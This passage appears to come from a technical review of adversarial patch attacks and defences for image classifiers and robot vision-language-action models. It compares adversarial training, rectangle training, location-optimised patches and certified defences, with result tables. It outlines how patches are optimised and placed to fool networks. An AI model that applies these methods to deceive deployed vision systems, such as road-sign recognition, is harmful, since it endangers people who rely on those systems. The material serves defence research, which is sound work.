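|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97.2 | 22.2 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Long | 93.2 | 10.0 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

The defence seems to solve most of the problem for old patches. New patches made against the defended model halve its success rate on the long tasks, where a robot has more chances to go wrong. The resulting 43.8% is still far above the 10.0% without adversarial training, so the training also protects against an attacker who knows the defended model.

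This defence protects much less well against a different kind of patch. With it, another robot model, OpenVLA, achieved 60.4% success on the Goal tasks under the attack used in training, but 2.8% under an attack that disrupts the model's attention. SARF, another form of adversarial fine-tuning, reached 74.6% and 73.0% respectively. SARF and the attention attack come from the same earlier paper. Their being developed together may partly explain SARF's good result against that attack, but it can't explain why SARF also did better against the first one. All of these patches were old ones in the sense above, and new ones would probably lower the figures.

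The periodic restarts were meant to add variety, but each one runs the same search from the same kind of noise. The comparison on Tiny ImageNet suggests that this kind of variety may not help much. An easy change to try would be starting some of the patches from pieces of real camera images.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the robustness can be transferred from one task to another. They subtracted the encoder's original weights from its hardened ones and added the difference to an encoder for tasks not used in the hardening. Combining the differences from two groups of tasks and rescaling the result gave 81.2% on Goal and 46.6% on Long under new patches, about the same as hardening on those tasks directly. The robustness the encoder learns from universal patches is apparently not specific to the training scenes.

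In tests on a physical robot arm with printed patches in view, this transferred defence raised the arm's average success rate from 20.3% to 45.8%.

Some defenses leave the model unchanged and detect patches while the robot is running. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), such a detector raised OpenVLA's success rate under three patch attacks from 0–7% to 42–73%, depending on the attack and the tasks. These rates overlap with those from adversarial fine-tuning, but the attacks differ, and so far no common test shows which approach is more robust to an attacker who adapts to it.

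## What happens when the patch is made for one image or put in the worst place?

In most of the tests so far, the attacker had one patch for all images and left its place to chance. An attacker who knows the image can compute a patch for it alone, which does at least as much damage, as the ordering of the risks shows. Choosing the place r as well can only raise the average loss further:

E[ max over ξ of L(θ, F(x, ξ, r), y) ] ≤ E[ max over ξ and r of L(θ, F(x, ξ, r), y) ]

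A network that resists patches made for each image and put in the worst place therefore also resists universal patches put in random places, as long as both kinds of patch are the same size and are allowed in the same places.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of image and ten patches, each of which fools the network on only one kind and at only one of 20 possible places. A universal patch at a random place then succeeds on 1/10 × 1/20 of the images, or 0.5%, which leaves the network with 99.5% accuracy. An attacker who picks the right patch for each image but places it at random succeeds on 5%, and one who also picks the right place succeeds every time, which reduces accuracy to 0%.

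Real attackers often have some freedom to tailor a patch to its target and choose where to put it. Someone who puts stickers on a particular stop sign knows the object and chooses the spot, but doesn't know exactly what photograph a passing car will take.

Croce and colleagues' random search attack gives a rough idea of how much an attacker gains by computing and placing a patch for each image. On one ImageNet network, such patches produced the attacker's chosen class 72.7% of the time at 40 × 40 pixels. Universal patches placed at random needed 50 × 50 pixels, 56% more area, to do about as well (70.8%). The comparison favours the image-specific attack, which could query the network up to 50,000 times per image, while the universal attack had 100,000 queries in total.

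### Training on rectangles in the worst place

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, wanted a defence against any object that covers part of a picture, whatever its shape. Their training attack works on each image separately:

1. Slide a mid-grey rectangle over the image in jumps of a few pixels, and compute the loss at every position.
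2. Leave the rectangle where the loss was highest.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside it to raise the loss further.

The network then trains on the image with the finished rectangle. Running PGD at every position would take far too long, so the algorithm chooses the position before optimising the content. But the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst for an optimised pattern.

Even with a grey rectangle, the search takes a lot of computation. On a 224 × 224 face image, moving the rectangle five pixels at a time gives up to 44 × 44 = 1,936 positions, and each needs a forward pass. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss once, on the unaltered image, and sums the squared gradients inside the rectangle at each position. It then tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 positions with the highest sums (ten for road signs).

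The best versions ran PGD inside the rectangle, using either 30 steps of size 8 or 50 steps of size 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Either setting is more than enough to turn a grey pixel black or white.

Wu and colleagues compared rectangle training with standard adversarial training on small perturbations, at ε = 4 and ε = 8. Training at ε = 16 failed to make progress, so they also tried a gradual version that starts at ε = 4 and doubles ε in stages. They also compared against randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common prediction.

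One of their tests used a network that recognises ten people, with an attack that changed only the pixels inside a pair of glasses frames (6.5% of the image). The most robust AT networks had less than 40% accuracy under strong versions of this attack. Their accuracy on clean images was below 70%, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary network. Rectangle training gave much higher accuracy under attack, although glasses are not rectangular.

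Another test put small stickers at fixed spots on 40 images of stop signs. The table gives the best version of each method, with accuracy on all kinds of road sign in the first column:

| Training | All signs, clean | Stop signs, clean | Stickers, 10 attack steps | Stickers, 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 100% | 42.5% | 25% |
| AT, ε raised to 16 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
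| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 100% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Rectangles, gradient shortcut | 95.8% | 100% | 85% | 84% |

With the full search, accuracy after 1,000 attack steps ranged from 71% to 90.5% across many settings of the rectangle's shape and the number of PGD steps in training. Even the lowest result was higher than the best result of either baseline. The full search also lowered accuracy on clean signs by six points, compared with three for the gradient shortcut.

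These two attacks fit their patterns to an image and keep them at a fixed place. Wu and colleagues also tested universal patches, which they pasted at random places and turned in random directions. In the face recognition test, accuracy depended on how much of the image the patch covered:

| Training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
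| AT, ε raised to 16 | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.8% | 62.0% | 36.3% | 33.8% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Rectangles of 100 × 50 pixels | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Rectangles of 70 × 70 pixels | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

The training rectangles covered about 10% of the image. The networks remained protected against much larger patches, but beyond a certain size that protection collapsed. Training used only patches made for one image at a time, so the networks' robustness to universal patches comes entirely from those.

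AT on small perturbations made some models more vulnerable to patches. With a patch covering 5% of the image, every AT network that Wu and colleagues trained was less accurate than the ordinary one, scoring between 22% and 57%. The FCOS detector in the work on PBCAT also became more vulnerable. On road signs, AT helped somewhat. Under a 10% patch, accuracy was 58.6% for the ordinary network, 70.2% for the best AT network and 88.4% for a network trained on rectangles.

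Wu and colleagues considered whether AT did poorly because it had failed to make the networks robust to anything or because it had made them robust to the wrong attack. The face network trained up to ε = 16 had 73.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8, while the ordinary network had 0%. So AT had worked against small perturbations, but the protection did not extend to attacks that change a few pixels a great deal.

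The universal attack in these tests was fairly weak. Wu and colleagues computed each face patch from only 27 images and each road-sign patch from 15, while the attack on Tiny ImageNet drew 160,000 images per run. An attack that uses so few images may fail to find much more damaging patches. Metzen and colleagues similarly object that nobody knows how rectangle training would hold up against their stronger attacks.

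They also object to the amount of computation rectangle training needs. With 50 PGD steps, each weight update takes 51 forward and backward passes, plus the search for where to put the rectangle. MAT takes six forward and backward passes and five extra forward passes. However, Wu and colleagues trained for only five epochs, while Metzen and colleagues trained for 75. With the gradient shortcut, rectangle training processed each image fewer times in total than MAT did. It also had an easier start, because the face network had pretrained layers and only ten people to tell apart.

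### Moving the patch while optimising it

In rectangle training, the place is final before the pattern exists. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, optimise the two together. Their attack starts with random colours at a random place and repeats two moves:

1. Change every pixel in the patch by one step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the valid range.
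2. Try shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right. Make the shift that raises the loss most, or leave the patch where it is if none does.

The four trial shifts need four extra forward passes per step. A cheaper version tries only one random direction, which needs one.

Rao and colleagues used patches of 8 × 8 pixels on images of 32 × 32, about 6% of the area. They kept the patches out of the central 10 × 10 pixels to leave the main object visible, so their results don't cover patches there. Half of each training batch was clean images, and the attack took 25 steps on the other half.

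The test attack was much longer. It ran 33 times on every image, 30 times with 100 steps and three times with 1,000, and an image counted as an error if any run succeeded. The table gives robust error in per cent, which is 100 minus robust accuracy, so lower is better. The road signs are German ones in 43 classes:

| Training patches | CIFAR-10, fixed place | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, optimised | Signs, fixed place | Signs, random | Signs, optimised |
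|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Random colours, no attack | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 6.7 | 69.2 | 79.9 |
| Attacked, fixed place | 63.4 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 3.0 | 85.6 | 93.9 |
| Attacked, random place | 51.0 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 3.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Attacked, one shift tried per step | 40.4 | 54.2 | 62.8 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Attacked, four shifts tried per step | 27.9 | 39.6 | 45.1 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 |

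Testing with the patch in only one fixed place is badly misleading on road signs. The network trained on patches in the top left corner had 3.0% error when the test patch was in that corner. When the attacker could move the patch, its error was 93.9%, higher than that of the network trained on random colours.

On CIFAR-10, optimising the patch's location in the test raises error only from 60.9% to 63.3% for the network trained with random locations. The rise may be small because the random-location attack presumably draws a new location for each of its 33 runs and keeps the worst result, which is already a crude search over locations. In a smaller test with three runs of 50 steps, the same network's error rose from 16.8% to 25.7% when the attacker could shift the patch.

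The difference between 16.8% and 60.9% for one network also shows how much a short attack can underestimate error. With three runs at random places, error was 16.8% after 50 steps and 18.1% after 100, which looks like convergence, but it rose to 37.9% after 500 steps and 57.2% after 1,000. The network was trained against 25-step attacks and had become robust to attacks of similar length. An evaluator who stopped at 100 steps would have reported about 82% accuracy instead of 43%.

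Adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy. Clean error on CIFAR-10 was 9.7% with ordinary training and 8.8% with four trial shifts per step, and on road signs it was 2.7% for both. Rao and colleagues suspect that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, the explanation already given for MAT's higher clean accuracy.

### A better place or more steps?

Trying four shifts per step makes the training attack use five times as many forward passes. Rao and colleagues therefore also compared the methods with exactly 50 forward passes each. All the figures below are robust error in per cent against patches that the attacker could shift in all four directions:

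| Training attack | Steps | CIFAR-10 | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random place | 50 | 35.7 | 20.0 |
| One shift tried per step | 25 | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Four shifts tried per step | 10 | 56.5 | 23.2 |

On CIFAR-10, using forward passes to improve the patch's pattern reduced error more than using them to search for a worse location. Doubling the steps from 25 to 50, with the patch placed at random, reduced error from 63.3% to 35.7%. Taking 25 steps and trying four shifts at each one gave 45.1% error and took 125 forward passes. On road signs, the extra steps did not help, and trying one shift per step gave half the error of random placement. Rao and colleagues trained only one network for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance, though the 28-point drop on CIFAR-10 seems too large to be chance alone.

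On Tiny ImageNet, the weak AT baseline computed a separate patch for each image in five steps and had 6% accuracy under universal patches. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training with 50 steps had 64% accuracy under a stronger type of attack. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and its patches covered 14% of the image, including the middle. Even so, AT's failure on Tiny ImageNet is more likely due to the short, weak inner loop than to the use of a separate patch for each image.

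### From one image to all images, and back

Rao and colleagues checked whether their training also protects against universal patches. They computed a patch for one chosen class, at a randomly chosen location that stayed the same for every image. With the patch, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 74.8%. The network trained with four trial shifts per step had an error rate of 9.1%, only slightly above its 8.8% on clean images.

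The same network had 45.1% error under patches made separately for each image. Robustness to image-specific patches carried over to universal ones, as the inequality requires, and accuracy was far higher under universal patches than under image-specific ones. Part of that gap may come from the test, which used only one target class and one location, so many universal patches were not tried.

Metzen and colleagues report no test of MAT, SAT or UAT against gradient attacks that optimize the patch or its position for each image. Under such attacks, SAT's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet could be no higher than the 6% it kept under universal patches, and UAT's no higher than the 9% it kept. AT's accuracy could also be at most 6%.

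MAT's accuracy under these attacks is at most 53%. Its training patches are partly fitted to single images and damaging places, which should give some protection, but each patch gets only five attack steps. Rao and colleagues trained their networks against 25-step attacks, and those networks still lost much of their apparent robustness under attacks of 1,000 steps. So MAT's accuracy under a long image-specific attack would probably be well below 53%.

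Metzen and colleagues report Patch-RS among their universal patch attacks but do not specify whether they ran the image-specific or the universal version, so the test does not establish what happens when a patch is made for one image.

The scores also suggest that the universal version of Patch-RS was used. On ImageNet, the image-specific version fooled two ordinary networks on 87.8% and 79.5% of images with patches covering only 0.8% of the area. The Tiny ImageNet patches covered about 18 times as large a share of the image, yet networks trained with AT, which had barely hardened them, kept 23% accuracy under Patch-RS, compared with 6% under the best universal gradient attack. An attack that tailored both the pattern and the position to each image should have lowered that accuracy much further. MAT's 57% accuracy under Patch-RS is therefore most likely another result about universal patches.

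### Guarantees instead of attacks

Tests with attacks give only an upper bound on accuracy against patches. A certified patch defence can prove, for a given image, that no patch up to a stated size will change the prediction. The share of images that are classified correctly and have such a proof is a lower bound on that accuracy. If the proof covers every pattern at every allowed place, it also covers universal patches and holds wherever an attack starts.

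A certified defence from 2020, which both Rao and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues discuss, uses interval bound propagation. For each possible patch location, the method calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that every unit in the network could take, whatever colours the patch pixels have. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no patch at that location can cause an error. However, the ranges widen with each layer and soon become too loose to prove anything unless training keeps them narrow.

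That restriction reduces accuracy. Metzen and colleagues write that the method considerably lowers clean accuracy and works only for tiny patches. Rao and colleagues, who used 8 × 8 pixel patches in their own training, judged its guarantees too weak for many practical uses even with patches of 2 × 2 or 5 × 5 pixels. Both criticisms concern one early method, and other ways of proving robustness may do better.

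A certificate also holds only for the changes it was computed for. Randomised smoothing can provide proofs too, but only for perturbations whose total size across all pixels is small. A patch far exceeds that limit because it completely replaces a few hundred or a few thousand pixels. In Wu and colleagues' face recognition test, smoothing had less than 20% accuracy even under fairly weak versions of the glasses attack.
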